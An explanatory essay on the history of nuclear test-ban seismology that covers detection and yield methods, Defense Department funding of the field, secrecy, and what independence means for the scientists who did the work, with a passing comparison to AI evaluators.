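# Defense Funding, Secrecy and the Independence of Nuclear Test-Ban Seismologists

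## What seismologists were asked to decide about a test ban

A nuclear test ban is an agreement between states to stop setting off nuclear explosions, or to keep them below a certain size. Other countries can detect an explosion in the open air by its radioactive debris, and one at sea by the sound it sends a long way through the water. An explosion deep enough underground keeps its debris buried, which leaves them little evidence except the shaking of the ground. So when the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain began to negotiate a ban in 1958, they needed seismologists, who until then had mostly studied earthquakes. Explosion seismology, the study of seismic waves from underground explosions, grew out of that need.

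In the United States, the Defense Department paid for most of this research and kept much of the best evidence secret, while the country's military chiefs wanted testing to continue. Whether the scientists involved count as independent depends on the definition, since a person can do without the government's money and still need its data. Organizations that test artificial intelligence systems face the same difficulty, as some of them rely on the systems' developers for money or access.

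### Detecting, identifying and measuring an explosion

Detection means noticing that a seismic event has happened and working out where. Seismometers can pick up remarkably small motions, but the ground never keeps still. Wind, ocean waves and even rush-hour traffic shake it, according to the *Executive Summary* of the Office of Technology Assessment's *Seismic Verification of Nuclear Testing Treaties* (1988), a study for the US Congress, and a signal has to stand out from this noise. By the 1980s it usually did. In 1985 a group of instruments in Norway recorded a Soviet explosion of a quarter of a kiloton from 3,800 kilometers away, at about thirty times the level of the noise. (The kiloton, a thousand tons of TNT, is the usual unit of yield, the energy an explosion releases. The Hiroshima bomb had a yield of roughly 13 to 15.)

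Seismologists in 1958 had far less data to work with. Only one fully contained underground nuclear explosion had taken place, the 1.7-kiloton Rainier test in Nevada the year before. The Atomic Energy Commission, which ran the US weapons program, announced that instruments had detected it no more than 400 kilometers away, then raised the figure to 3,700 after scientists protested. The larger figure was also doubtful. It rested on a record from Alaska, and Richards and Zavales (1996) point out in *Seismological Methods for Monitoring a CTBT* that the instrument there registered numerous signals of similar strength within the same 24 hours. About ten earthquakes a day produce waves comparable to Rainier's, so an analyst has to match the signals at one station with those at others before attributing them to a single event.

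Seismologists also made errors in locating events, because seismic waves travel at different speeds through different parts of the Earth's crust. In December 1961 the United States detonated Gnome, a 3-kiloton device, 350 meters underground in New Mexico salt. The recorded signals suggested a depth of about 130 kilometers, and any analyst would have called an event that deep an earthquake.

Telling an explosion from an earthquake was the hardest of the three tasks in the early years. An explosion pushes outward in every direction. An earthquake happens when two blocks of crust slip past each other, so the ground at some distant stations should first move down rather than up. Early negotiators hoped to use this "first motion" to identify earthquakes, but it proved unreliable because the start of a wave usually emerges from the noise so gradually that nobody can tell which way the trace moved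 first.

A better method of telling explosions from earthquakes came too late for the negotiations that ended in 1963. Seismologists compared body waves, which pass through the Earth's deep interior, with surface waves, which travel along its surface. Explosions produce weaker surface waves than earthquakes with equally strong body waves. One underground explosion in the Aleutian Islands had a surface-wave magnitude of only 3.9, while a comparable earthquake would have reached about 6.1. Magnitude is logarithmic, so each whole unit means waves ten times as large. In Nevada the gap was smaller, averaging 0.8 of a unit, or about sixfold.

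Seismologists always had some doubt about small events. More than 90 percent of seismic events in the Soviet Union were too deep or in too implausible a place to be explosions, but small events are more numerous, and quarry blasts produce signals much like those of nuclear tests. A country might also hide a test by decoupling, which means setting off the bomb in a large underground cavity to muffle it. Albert Latter, a physicist at the RAND Corporation, calculated in 1959 that this could shrink the signal by a factor of as much as 300. By 1988 the *Executive Summary* put the figure at 70 for low-frequency waves and at 7 to 10 for high-frequency ones. It concluded that decoupling was not a credible threat above 10 kilotons, but found no convincing evidence that monitors could identify a decoupled test below 1 or 2 kilotons. Experts' estimates of the lowest yield that monitors could reliably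 police ranged from 1 to 10 kilotons.

The last task, estimating yield, matters when a treaty permits explosions up to a limit. Seismologists convert magnitude into yield with a relation of the form

m = a + b log Y

where m is the magnitude, Y is the yield in kilotons, and a and b depend largely on the rock. For explosions in wet tuff, a volcanic rock, at the Nevada Test Site, Richards and Zavales cite values of 3.92 for a and 0.81 for b. A 150-kiloton explosion then has a magnitude of about 5.7, and an error of only a quarter of a unit doubles or halves the estimated yield.

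Part of the error in yield estimates is random scatter, which shrinks as analysts combine methods. In the 1980s officials commonly gave the uncertainty for Soviet tests as a factor of two, meaning that if the best estimate was 150 kilotons, the true yield would lie between 75 and 300 kilotons in 95 cases out of 100. Combining three independent methods, each good to a factor of two, reduces the factor to about 1.5. Averaging does not reduce a systematic error such as magnitude bias, the difference in magnitude between explosions of equal yield at two test sites because the rock beneath them differs. To correct for that bias, a seismologist needs explosions of known yield at that site, and the government that sets off a bomb knows its yield better than anyone else. So outside scientists probably depended on governments more for yield data than for detecting explosions.

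### Why doubt about monitoring had political weight

Seismologists can estimate the chance that a 2-kiloton test would go undetected. Deciding whether a country should accept that chance requires judgments outside seismology about how much a hidden test of that size would help the cheater, how likely cheating is, and what benefits to expect from the treaty. The *Executive Summary* states that nobody can call a treaty verifiable or unverifiable without making a value judgment of this kind.

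In practice the two questions were connected. Each suspicious event that monitors could not identify was a reason to send inspectors, and the Soviet government regarded inspectors as spies. In the winter of 1962–63 President Kennedy asked for 8 to 10 inspections a year on Soviet territory, and Khrushchev offered 2 or 3. By then new data had cut the estimated number of shallow Soviet earthquakes above magnitude 4.75 from about 100 a year to about 40, which should have made agreement easier. The two sides still failed to agree and settled for a treaty that allowed underground tests to continue.

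Sykes and Evernden (1982), in *The Verification of a Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban*, write that the main impediment to a total ban was the American and British contention that nobody could verify compliance, both in the talks that led to the 1963 treaty and again from 1977 to 1980. Richards and Zavales are a little more cautious about the first round, writing that the belief that seismology was inadequate "helped strongly" to prevent a comprehensive treaty. They add that by the late 1960s seismologists could do what the United States had wanted in 1963.

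The stated reason was not necessarily the real one, though. Kennedy also needed two-thirds of the Senate to approve a treaty, and his military chiefs wanted underground tests to continue regardless of what seismologists could detect. An official who opposed a ban because he wanted testing to continue had an incentive to talk about verification instead, because it sounded like a technical objection.

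The two camps needed to disagree very little about the seismology. Sykes and Evernden held that networks of instruments could monitor a total ban with high reliability. *Seismic verification of a comprehensive test ban*, a paper in *Science* from the Lawrence Livermore weapons laboratory, concluded that even extensive networks inside a country could not ensure the identification of every explosion. Both statements can be true. *Seismic verification of underground explosions* goes further and sets a standard that no seismologist could have met. It calls a verifiable comprehensive ban "a contradiction in terms", on the ground that no technology can give absolute assurance about very small explosions.

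### Three treaties and where they stand

The Limited Test Ban Treaty of 1963 forbids nuclear explosions in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water. It has no end date and remains in force. The treaty greatly benefited public health but did very little to slow weapons development, because the nuclear powers moved their testing underground. They carried out more than 1,500 underground tests over the next thirty years, about one a week.

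In the Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit underground weapons tests to 150 kilotons. Both said they would respect the limit, but the US Senate withheld its consent for years, and the treaty took effect only in December 1990. It is still in force, though it has had little practical effect since the two countries stopped testing in the early 1990s. While they were testing, yield estimates had legal consequences, because a magnitude reading could be evidence of a violation.

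The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 bans every nuclear explosion, however small, but is not in force. CTBTO (2026), the organization in Vienna that is building the treaty's monitoring system, counts 188 signatures and 179 ratifications. To take effect, the treaty needs ratification by 44 particular states, and nine of those ratifications are missing. The Korea Times' *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty* (2026) lists the nine states: the United States, China, Iran, Egypt and Israel have signed without ratifying; India, Pakistan and North Korea have not signed; and Russia revoked its ratification in 2023. Late in 2025, the United States and Russia both threatened to resume testing.

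The monitoring system works although the treaty is not in force, and 307 of its 337 planned facilities are certified. In *Меня тревожит, когда государства допускают возвращение к ядерным испытаниям* ("It worries me when states entertain a return to nuclear testing"), Robert Floyd, the head of the organization, told the Kommersant journalist Elena Chernenko that the network can detect an explosion of 500 tons or more anywhere on Earth. He also said that this threshold would never reach zero. International inspectors could investigate smaller events, but only once the treaty takes effect.

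The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations* reports that in February 2026 the US government accused China of conducting a secret test on 22 June 2020, and that a US official put its magnitude at about 2.75. China denies the charge. CTBTO (2026) confirmed that its network had recorded two very small events that day, twelve seconds apart. Both were far below the 500-ton level, and ThePrint reported Floyd as saying that this data alone did not allow a confident assessment of their cause. Much as in 1958, seismologists could detect the events but not identify them, although these events were far smaller.

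### Who did the work, and who wanted testing to continue

Two parts of the US Defense Department dominated explosion seismology. ARPA, the Advanced Research Projects Agency (later DARPA), managed Vela Uniform, a research program on the seismic detection of underground tests. The program began in 1959 and soon far exceeded all earlier support for the field. AFTAC, the Air Force Technical Applications Center, runs the government's detection system, most of which is classified. Neither agency designed bombs, and monitoring would have been needed as much under a test ban as during the arms race, so their stake in continued testing was indirect.

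When the Senate considered the 1963 test-ban treaty, General Maxwell Taylor, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, named four safeguards as conditions for the military's support. One was an extensive program of underground tests. Another was a better ability to monitor the treaty, which required better seismology.

The weapons laboratories at Los Alamos and Livermore had the clearest interest because they designed the warheads. Donald Kerr, a former director of Los Alamos, described testing as "intimately intertwined" with that work. In 1963 John Foster, the director of Livermore, urged the Senate to reject even the limited treaty. Norris Bradbury of Los Alamos supported it on condition that the government vigorously pursue underground testing. The laboratories also employed scientists who wrote about whether a ban could be verified, as the Livermore paper in *Science* shows.

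Universities built no weapons, so seismologists at Columbia University's Lamont observatory near New York, which did much of the early research on surface waves, stood to lose nothing directly if testing stopped. But they needed grants. It is hard to say whether that gave them a reason to support or oppose a ban, because a government will pay for research on monitoring when it thinks monitoring is inadequate, and also when it has signed a treaty that it must monitor.

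In the Soviet Union the state employed everyone concerned, from the institutes of the Academy of Sciences to the military's own monitoring service. It had the opposite interest in the technical argument, because it wanted few inspectors on its soil and so preferred to hear that seismology already worked well. It also decided whom foreigners could meet. During the final negotiations in Moscow in 1963, the Americans tried to arrange for Frank Press, the one seismologist in their delegation, to talk with his Soviet colleagues, but their hosts said that all of them were out of town or otherwise unavailable.

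### Four things "independence" can mean

Suppose the US government announces that a Soviet explosion had a yield of 250 kilotons, far over the limit, but four seismologists suspect it was closer to 150.

Ames has a university salary and has never taken a defense grant. She is financially independent, meaning that she does not rely on a body with a stake in the finding for income or research money. But the records behind the announcement are in a classified archive and she has no others, so she can do little more than tell a newspaper that she is skeptical.

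Baker depends on ARPA grants, but on this question he is freer than Ames because he has independent access, meaning that he can get the data needed to check a claim without permission from those who made it or are its subject. He uses records from the World-Wide Standardized Seismograph Network, which was built with Vela Uniform money in the 1960s and whose records any scientist may consult. He measures the magnitude and publishes his working, and a stranger in Sweden repeats the calculation. ARPA may drop him next year, a real risk that might have kept a more timid man quiet, but once the calculation is in print, its standing no longer depends on who paid for it.

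Cole works at a weapons laboratory and holds a security clearance, which lets him see classified information on condition that he does not disclose it. He has seen better records than Baker will ever see. But he lacks freedom to speak, which means being able to publish a finding, welcome or not, without prior approval or penalty. His access is not independent either, because the government that made the claim can revoke his clearance.

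Dahl directs an observatory in a neutral country, and Washington and Moscow both trust what he reports. He has perceived neutrality, which means the parties to a dispute accept him as impartial, whether or not he is. If one of the two governments secretly pays for his observatory, he will still be seen as neutral until somebody finds out. Baker may be scrupulously fair and never be seen as neutral, because Moscow will point to his grants.

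Lynn Sykes, the Columbia seismologist who wrote the 1982 article with Evernden, joined the US team that negotiated the Threshold Treaty in 1974. In Columbia Climate School's *Ear to the Ground, Listening for Nuclear Blasts*, he recalls that "just two people" controlled virtually all the information on converting seismic measurements into Soviet yields, and that officials at ARPA tried to "bottle the subject up". He was complaining about limits on access and speech, not about money. His account needs support from other records because he was one participant recalling events decades later, after campaigning for a ban. Paul Richards, also of Columbia, acknowledges more than thirty years of support from ARPA, Air Force research offices and other government agencies, yet he and Zavales concluded that key government advisers had underrated what seismology could do. Military funding did not prevent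 that conclusion, though it was much safer to publish in 1996 than it would have been in 1963.

Auditors make a related distinction between independence in fact and independence in appearance. An auditor is independent in fact if no outside interest affects her judgment, and independent in appearance if a reasonable person who knew the circumstances would see no reason to doubt her judgment. Nobody can inspect a state of mind, so the profession's rules deal largely with circumstances, such as whether the auditor owns shares in the client. Money, access and freedom to speak are also circumstances, which make honest judgment easier but don't guarantee it. Perceived neutrality resembles independence in appearance, except that the people judging it are parties to the dispute. They may be neither reasonable nor well informed, and sometimes they have an interest in not believing the expert.

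In 1959 Carl Romney, an Air Force seismologist, told Congress that each year 100 to 500 earthquakes in the Soviet Union and China would be indistinguishable from 5-kiloton explosions. By the early 1970s, Richards and Zavales report, the correct figure had turned out to be about zero. Romney's error favored the opponents of a ban, who included much of the military he worked for. But only two of the eight American underground explosions in the latest series had produced usable records, and a financially independent seismologist could have made the same mistake from the same data. A single wrong estimate is weak evidence of dependence, much weaker than a long run of errors in the same direction would be.

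Accurate results were not always believed. In 1960 Soviet scientists reported that 660 tons of TNT, fired underground in Kirgizia, had shaken the ground as strongly as a 5-kiloton nuclear explosion in Nevada would. Latter refused to accept this because the Soviets "have not given any confirmatory details". Richards and Zavales think the report was about right, but Latter's refusal was reasonable because he had no way to check it.

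A scientist can also hold strong opinions and still be independent. Sykes wanted a test ban and said so for decades. When an interviewer asked whether one can draw a line between science and activism, he answered, "I think there isn't a line." Edward Teller, the Livermore physicist who told the Senate that the 1963 treaty would give away the country's future safety, opposed a ban just as firmly. A conviction can distort a person's reading of a seismogram as surely as a paycheck can. But an employer or sponsor can threaten to take the paycheck away, and readers who know a scientist's politics can allow for them if they can see the seismogram.

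## How the Defense Department came to fund explosion seismology

In 1958 the entire US government spent about $500,000 on seismology. By 1961 it was spending almost $30 million a year, and Vela Uniform accounted for nearly all of the increase. Both figures come from *Need For A National Earthquake Research Program*, a 1972 report by the General Accounting Office, Congress's auditor.

### From the Berkner panel to ARPA Order 102

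The field that received this money was small and badly equipped. The National Academies' *Early History of Seismic Networks and Instrumentation* describes a handful of devoted people doing most of the work with very little money. At the end of the Second World War, most of the world's observatories had no properly calibrated instruments, and the instruments differed between observatories, so seismologists could not reliably compare a wave's size in one place with its size in another. Reliable clocks, which seismologists need to locate an event from the arrival times of its waves, became widely available only after the war. One of the few coordinated networks belonged to the Jesuits, who had been setting up seismographs in their colleges since 1900.

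In the summer of 1958 scientists from eight countries met in Geneva to work out how to monitor a test ban. They proposed a worldwide network of about 180 staffed stations, which they thought could tentatively identify underground explosions as small as 5 kilotons. Their only records of an underground nuclear test were from Rainier. That October the United States fired several more underground tests in the Hardtack II series, and American seismologists concluded from the new records that small explosions were much harder to detect and identify than the Geneva experts had thought. This was awkward for American diplomats, who were already negotiating on the basis of the Geneva report.

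The State Department asked for help, and the president's science adviser appointed a panel under Lloyd Berkner. Its formal name was the Panel on Seismic Improvement, and its task was to find ways of strengthening the Geneva network without adding staffed stations. In its first report, the Panel on Seismic Improvement (1959) picked out four methods:

- Analysts could use long surface waves to identify as earthquakes at least a quarter of the events as strong as a 5-kiloton explosion.
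- Unstaffed stations 170 kilometers apart could fill the gaps between the staffed ones. The panel put the equipment at $10,000 to $30,000 per station, before roads and installation.
- Each staffed station could have 100 seismometers instead of 10.
- Seismometers several thousand feet down a borehole might pick up signals a tenth as strong, if engineers could make them work at that depth.

The panel added that governments had supported seismology less than many other sciences, and that vigorous research was certain to improve detection in ways nobody could yet predict. It also wanted the world's existing observatories to get new instruments within a year, even if the United States had to supply them alone.

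Frank Press and Hugo Benioff of Caltech and Jack Oliver of Columbia all sat on the panel, so some of the people recommending money for seismology worked at universities that could expect to receive it. The field was so small that the government probably had few other seismologists to ask. The panel also had members with less to gain, such as the physicist Hans Bethe and the statistician John Tukey.

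A further report, on the need for basic research, followed at the end of March 1959. In June Senator Clinton Anderson, who chaired the congressional committee on atomic energy, asked the science adviser what the administration was doing about the recommendations, and offered to help if it needed more money from Congress. On September 2 the Defense Department started a research program and made funds available to ARPA. Under Order Number 102, issued a few weeks later, ARPA paid the Air Force to do research on monitoring nuclear tests. This was the beginning of the Vela program, which included Vela Uniform as well as satellites and other sensors to detect explosions above ground, as DARPA's *Vela* recounts.

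The Defense Department was a little surprising as the choice to fund and direct research on whether a test ban could be verified. *Science and Politics in Early Nuclear Test Ban Negotiations*, by the historian Kai-Henrik Barth, reports that President Eisenhower and his secretary of state leaned toward a ban in 1958, while the Defense Department and the Atomic Energy Commission opposed steps in that direction. But the department also had a practical need for the research, since the Air Force was responsible for detecting foreign tests. No civilian agency was spending on anything like this scale. The National Science Foundation, the government's main funder of basic research, spent only $1.2 million on earthquake research as late as 1965.

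### How much money, and what share of the total

Barth says that in the early 1960s the Defense Department raised government funding for seismological research by a factor of more than 30. GAO reported an increase from $500,000 to almost $30 million, a factor of almost 60. The National Research Council's *Responsibilities and Requirements of a Growing Science* (1969) gives only a tenfold increase over five years, but that figure refers to the research effort at universities and companies. Government money also paid for building and running instruments, so it could easily have grown faster than research did.

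The National Research Council's *Research Required to Support Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty Monitoring* (1997) has the best budget series. Spending on seismology before 1970 totaled $202 million, or about $20 million a year. ARPA's budget for seismic research and the development of arrays (groups of linked seismometers) was $31 million in 1970 and $20 million in 1971. It fell to $8 million in 1979, then rose to $18 million in 1982 and 1983.

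The budget fell by 74 percent from 1970 to 1979, before adjusting for inflation. US consumer prices nearly doubled over the same period, so what ARPA's budget could buy fell by about 86 percent. The 1970 budget was unusually large, however, and the fall from 1971 to 1979 was 60 percent before inflation. These figures leave out AFTAC's operations, so they understate the government's total spending on detecting explosions.

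GAO dates the decline to 1964, by which time Vela Uniform had achieved many of its research goals. That is hard to reconcile with a budget of $31 million in 1970, unless spending on arrays was keeping the total up while research grants shrank. The 1969 National Research Council committee did complain that the program's change of emphasis was markedly reducing support for basic research. But the committee had an interest in that support. Most of its members were university seismologists, Oliver was its chairman, and it went on to propose a ten-year national program in seismology costing about $503 million.

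Until 1983 ARPA gave universities about $6 million a year, and the Air Force's own research office had roughly another $500,000 a year to spend. If the $6 million was fairly steady, universities received about a fifth of ARPA's seismic budget in 1970 and three-quarters of it in 1979. The cuts of the 1970s would then have fallen mainly on hardware and the companies that built it. University seismologists would have lost purchasing power more slowly, through inflation.

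People often say the military paid for "most" of American seismology, and its share can be roughly estimated from GAO's figures for the National Science Foundation.

| $ million | 1970 | 1971 |
|---|---|---|
| ARPA, seismic research and arrays | 31 | 20 |
| ARPA, portion reaching universities | about 6 | about 6 |
| National Science Foundation, all earthquake research | 3.2 | 4.1 |
| National Science Foundation, geophysics only | 2.5 | 1.5 |

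The foundation's larger figure includes earthquake engineering, such as research on how buildings respond to shaking. If all of the foundation's money went to universities, and the Air Force office's $500,000 is counted as military money, "most" seems to mean about 61 percent of the 1971 total from these funders, or 81 percent without the engineering. This is an estimate, because other agencies also paid for some university research.

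The military share was almost certainly higher for explosion seismology. The foundation tried to support earthquake research outside other agencies' missions, and detecting explosions was plainly part of the Defense Department's. A university seismologist would have had trouble finding civilian money for this kind of work.

GAO counted $14.6 million of earthquake research in fiscal 1971 at government agencies other than ARPA, so ARPA's $20 million was about 58 percent of the combined total. That share slightly understates the military contribution, because some of the civilian agencies' spending was money from the Defense Department and the Atomic Energy Commission. Between 1967 and 1971 the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) and its predecessor spent $25.8 million on earthquake work. Other agencies reimbursed 48 percent of it, and most of that money came from the Defense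 Department and the Atomic Energy Commission. In 1970 NOAA's research laboratories decided to stop seeking reimbursed projects so that they would depend less on outside funds. The Geological Survey, which was building up a similar program, continued to seek them.

### How the money reached scientists

ARPA passed most of the research money through the Air Force. The Air Force Office of Scientific Research gave grants for basic work, and from 1983 to 1990 an Air Force laboratory administered the fundamental research that ARPA funded. In the mid-1990s ARPA, AFTAC and the Energy Department paid directly for the development of complete monitoring systems, and that money went mainly to private companies.

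By the 1990s the usual way to apply for funding was through a Broad Agency Announcement, an open call that lists research problems and invites anyone to propose ways of solving them. At the Air Force research office, other scientists reviewed each proposal for quality, and AFTAC and ARPA reviewed it for relevance to monitoring. The office considered both when deciding what to fund. The competition was genuine, and seismologists could enter it without Pentagon connections. But the agencies that would use the results had a say in which work went ahead, so an excellent proposal with no bearing on monitoring was at a disadvantage.

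Contracts also paid for training, and the 1969 committee credited Vela Uniform with training many new scientists. The practice continues at the University of Alaska Fairbanks, whose share of one recent government award pays for two graduate students for five years. A professor who lost a contract might therefore lose students too, so universities had a reason to care about renewal even where professors' salaries were secure.

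### What the money bought

The World-Wide Standardized Seismograph Network (WWSSN) grew out of the recommendation to supply new instruments to existing observatories. Its stations used the same calibrated equipment so that their records could be compared. Differences between seismograms would then reflect the event or the rock the waves had crossed, and scientists could combine readings from many countries without first correcting for differences between instruments. GAO described the network as having about 115 stations in more than 60 countries and territories. NOAA filmed and distributed the records.

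The National Research Council includes the WWSSN in the $202 million spent before 1970 but does not list its cost separately. The Defense Department paid to build the network in a few years, but its enthusiasm faded, and the network needed civilian money to keep running. From fiscal 1968 the National Science Foundation helped pay for the foreign stations and for processing their data. In 1977 a National Academies panel asked for stable funding within the Geological Survey for a newer generation of global stations, and for digital recorders at about 50 of the old ones.

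The Large Aperture Seismic Array in Montana was a very different kind of purchase. An array has many seismometers, and waves from a distant explosion reach some of them slightly before others. A computer delays the signals so that they line up, then adds them together. The explosion's waves reinforce one another, while the background noise, which differs from place to place, partly cancels out. In the ideal case, an array of N instruments improves the signal-to-noise ratio by a factor of √N.

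In theory, going from 10 seismometers to 100 should improve the signal-to-noise ratio by √10, or about 3.2. The Berkner panel was reasonably certain only of a factor between 1.5 and 2.5, presumably because instruments close together pick up much of the same noise. The Montana array had 525 seismometers, for a theoretical improvement of √525, or about 23, over a single instrument. Its builders spread them over an area roughly 150 kilometers across.

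*Interview of Harry Sonnemann* (Barth, 1998) records the memories of the engineer who managed the seismic array project for ARPA. Sonnemann gave the cost as $10 million, about 5 percent of everything spent on seismology before 1970. The array's main purpose was to monitor the Soviet test site near Semipalatinsk, in Kazakhstan, where the designers hoped to detect explosions down to magnitude 4. The idea came from a secret Navy project to track submarines with thousands of underwater microphones. Robert Frosch had directed the laboratory behind that project before he took over ARPA's office for detecting nuclear tests. Seismologists doubted that a method designed for the ocean would work in rock, and in Sonnemann's view ARPA would not have built the array without Frosch.

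The Air Force wanted 21 staffed stations, each recording on magnetic tape. Sonnemann rejected this, partly because of the expense and partly because somebody would have had to collect a truckload of tapes every day and play them back in sync. Crews instead buried about a thousand miles of cable, and telephone lines carried the signals to a processing center in Billings. MIT's Lincoln Laboratory did most of the design, and IBM built the signal processor. The Air Force also objected to lightning protection, so Sonnemann had it installed on a single group of 25 seismometers. The first serious storm destroyed the amplifiers on the other 500, and the Air Force then installed the protection everywhere.

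The array was running by June 1965, and Sonnemann said that within weeks it achieved the improvement its designers had predicted. He was speaking more than thirty years later about a project he had managed, so he may have been generous. He also recalled that the office of the secretary of defense asked how many such arrays it would take to monitor the whole world. ARPA answered 11, at a cost of $110 million, and the office set the money aside for three or four days before changing its mind. ARPA later supported a smaller array in Norway, much closer to Semipalatinsk.

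### Congress steps in, and who pays now

During the 1980s ARPA put a growing share of its seismic budget into regional arrays and a computer center that later became the prototype data center for the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty, and university research suffered. In 1990 Congress moved some of ARPA's money to the Air Force Office of Scientific Research for what it called "a university based research program".

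The new program paid for university work from 1991 to 1996. It issued 57 grants or contracts, and from 1993 it spent $3.3 million a year on them. The money was now safe from ARPA's engineers, but it still came out of the defense budget, which caused the program difficulties every year. Many leading seismologists chose not to take part. By then they evidently had other ways to support themselves or were willing to work on something else, which seismologists in the 1960s would have found harder.

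Other agencies made up much of the gap. In fiscal 1995 the Air Force's Phillips Laboratory had $11.3 million for monitoring research from seven sources. The largest was the Energy Department, which provided $3.67 million, followed by AFTAC and ARPA. Including the university program, universities and some contractors could compete for about $12 million a year in 1995 and 1996. Despite the variety of sources, the amount open to competition fell to $8.8 million, including $7.1 million for seismology, when the Defense Department merged its programs in 1997 and the Energy Department cut back its outside grants.

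*Seismology in Support of Negotiation, Implementation, and Verification of Nuclear Test Ban* (Jih, 2024), a conference talk by a State Department official, says that the Defense Department handed responsibility for applied seismological research to the Energy Department in 1994. The handover seems to have been partial, since the Defense Department still had $29.1 million for test-ban monitoring in 1997. But the Energy Department was becoming the larger presence. That year it spent $11.6 million on seismic methods at four of its national laboratories, more than the Defense Department was offering in open competition to all seismologists. One of the main funders of research on detecting tests was now the department that designed the weapons, since the Energy Department also owns Los Alamos and Livermore.

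The same two departments still pay for much of the work. *UAF receives funding to enhance nuclear proliferation detection* (Boyce, 2024) reports that the Energy Department's National Nuclear Security Administration awarded $50 million over five years to two groups of universities, 27 institutions in all. That is $10 million a year through 2025 and 2026. The money covers detecting explosions and other signs of weapons work, such as mining or running a reactor. The universities work with the Energy Department's national laboratories.

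In 2018 the Defense Department made the Geophysical Institute at the University of Alaska Fairbanks a center for detecting nuclear explosions, with a five-year contract worth up to $46.7 million (Mitchell 2018, *Geophysical Institute eligible for long-term defense research funding*). The designation allows the department to give the institute long-term funding without a competition, and the institute still held it in August 2024. This funding is more secure than the annual grants of the 1990s, but it also ties the institute to a single customer.

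The State Department runs a smaller program, whose seismic research peaked between 2018 and 2021. Jih said in 2024 that the department was looking for a sustainable way to continue the program in a difficult budget climate. Scientists who would rather not take government money have few alternatives. The Seismological Society of America's *Federal Investment in Seismology Matters* says that seismology has no private funders comparable to the federal government. The society is arguing for federal money, but the budgets since 1959 give little reason to doubt the claim.

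## Whether the money shaped what was studied and found

According to the argument that military money influenced explosion seismology, seismologists adjusted their work to suit the Defense Department because it paid for most of that work, had a stake in whether they could verify a test ban, and could withdraw its support from anyone who displeased it.

Seismologists could have adjusted their work to suit their sponsors by studying different questions, withholding unwelcome opinions, or distorting results. It is normal for scientists who depend on grants to choose questions with the sponsor in mind, but distorting results is fraud, so evidence that seismologists did the first is not evidence that they did the second.

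*Resurgent Militarism in Academia* (1981), an article in the left-wing scientists' magazine Science for the People, describes military support as a "career package" of research contracts, consulting fees, seats on advisory panels and access to classified information. It argues that scientists who accept the package come to think as the Pentagon does, without being threatened. One of its examples is a 1978 report from Frank Press, the seismologist from the Berkner panel, who by then was the president's science adviser. Press urged the Pentagon to expand its research program, partly to create a pool of scientists "acquainted with DOD needs". But the article's evidence is mostly about budgets and official intentions, and much less about whether the package changed anyone's findings.

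### How well the premises hold up

It is mostly true that university seismologists depended on defense money. In 1971 the Defense Department provided well over half of the universities' money for earthquake research, and probably a larger share for explosion seismology. University physicists had earlier been even more dependent on the military. *Cold War Classroom* (Kaiser, 2020) cites the historian Paul Forman's figures, which show that the military provided 96 percent of the funding for academic physics research in 1949 and 98 percent in 1954.

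The seismologist Charles Archambeau arrived at Caltech as a graduate student in 1959, and defense contracts supported him and most of his classmates, according to Barth's notes on an interview with him (*Charles Archambeau*, 1998). He recalled that oil companies paid nothing to train scientists, and that the National Science Foundation became a bigger source of funding only after the Alaska earthquake of 1964.

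Defense Department officials did not all share one opinion on a test ban. The department opposed moves toward a ban in 1958, but the officials who awarded its grants had other concerns. Archambeau remembered Bill Best, who funded basic research for the Air Force, as mainly wanting to educate young seismologists. Carl Romney, at AFTAC, mostly paid companies to develop systems. John DeNoyer, a Vela manager at ARPA, favored a test ban, according to *Oral history interview with John M. DeNoyer* (Barth, 1998). Seismologists could look through the topics each office wanted to fund and apply where their chances seemed best.

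The department could withdraw support by cutting budgets, and did so in the 1970s. Singling out one seismologist was harder because panels of other seismologists ranked the proposals. Archambeau could not recall a Caltech proposal that failed outright, though some came back for changes. He was more wary of panels full of his competitors, since the field was small and people bore grudges. But Caltech's department was one of the strongest in the country, and its scientists probably had less to fear than most.

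### Decoupling and the choice of questions

Research on decoupling, a way of concealing underground explosions, is a good place to look for influence on what people studied. Barth reports that Edward Teller suggested the idea in 1958 to scientists at the RAND Corporation, a research institute with close ties to the Air Force. Teller and Latter, who helped work out the theory, both wanted testing to continue, and they wrote a book together that argued against a ban.

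In an ordinary underground test, the bomb sits tightly packed in rock, and much of its energy goes into melting and deforming that rock. In a large cavity, most of the energy goes into raising the pressure of the gas instead. If the pressure stays low enough, the surrounding rock springs back to its original shape and the seismic waves are much weaker. Latter's criterion for "low enough" was

p ≤ 0.5 ρgh

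where p is the pressure on the cavity wall, ρ is the density of the rock, g is gravitational acceleration and h is the depth. The right-hand side is half the pressure from the weight of the rock overhead. At a depth of one kilometer in salt it comes to about 100 times atmospheric pressure, and a 1-kiloton bomb needs a cavity roughly 50 meters across. The volume has to grow in step with the yield, so hiding a large bomb would take an enormous hole.

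If a cavity could weaken the signal 300-fold, a 300-kiloton explosion, twenty times the size of the Hiroshima bomb, would look like a 1-kiloton one. Teller and Latter, who had raised the question, opposed a test ban and had every reason to hope that the theory was right. But Hans Bethe, a prominent supporter of arms control, also accepted it and argued for it alongside Latter when American and Soviet scientists met in 1959.

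The first experiment, Cowboy, used chemical explosives. Engineers fired eight charges in two spherical cavities in a salt dome and nine tightly packed charges for comparison, with instruments about 4 and 7 kilometers away. RAND's *Concealment of Underground Explosions*, a report for the Atomic Energy Commission, concluded that the principle was correct and that 300 was still the best estimate. It added that a country could probably hide a 20-kiloton explosion from the proposed Geneva network in a cavity no bigger than some existing ones.

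*Use of Large Cavities to Reduce Seismic Waves from Underground Explosions* bases the figure of 300 on a comparison between the calculated signal from a 1.7-kiloton explosion in a salt cavity and the measured signal from Rainier, an explosion of the same yield in tuff. The figure therefore combines the effect of the cavity with the effect of changing the rock.

A cleaner test required two nuclear explosions in the same rock. Appendix E of the National Research Council's *The Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* (2012) describes how the United States did this in Mississippi. The first explosion, Salmon, had a yield of 5.3 kilotons and was tightly packed in a salt dome, where it left a cavity 16.7 meters in radius. In 1966 the government set off a 0.38-kiloton bomb, Sterling, inside that cavity. Seismologists compared the two sets of waves, allowed for the difference in yield, and calculated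 that the cavity had weakened the signal by a factor of 72, give or take 8.

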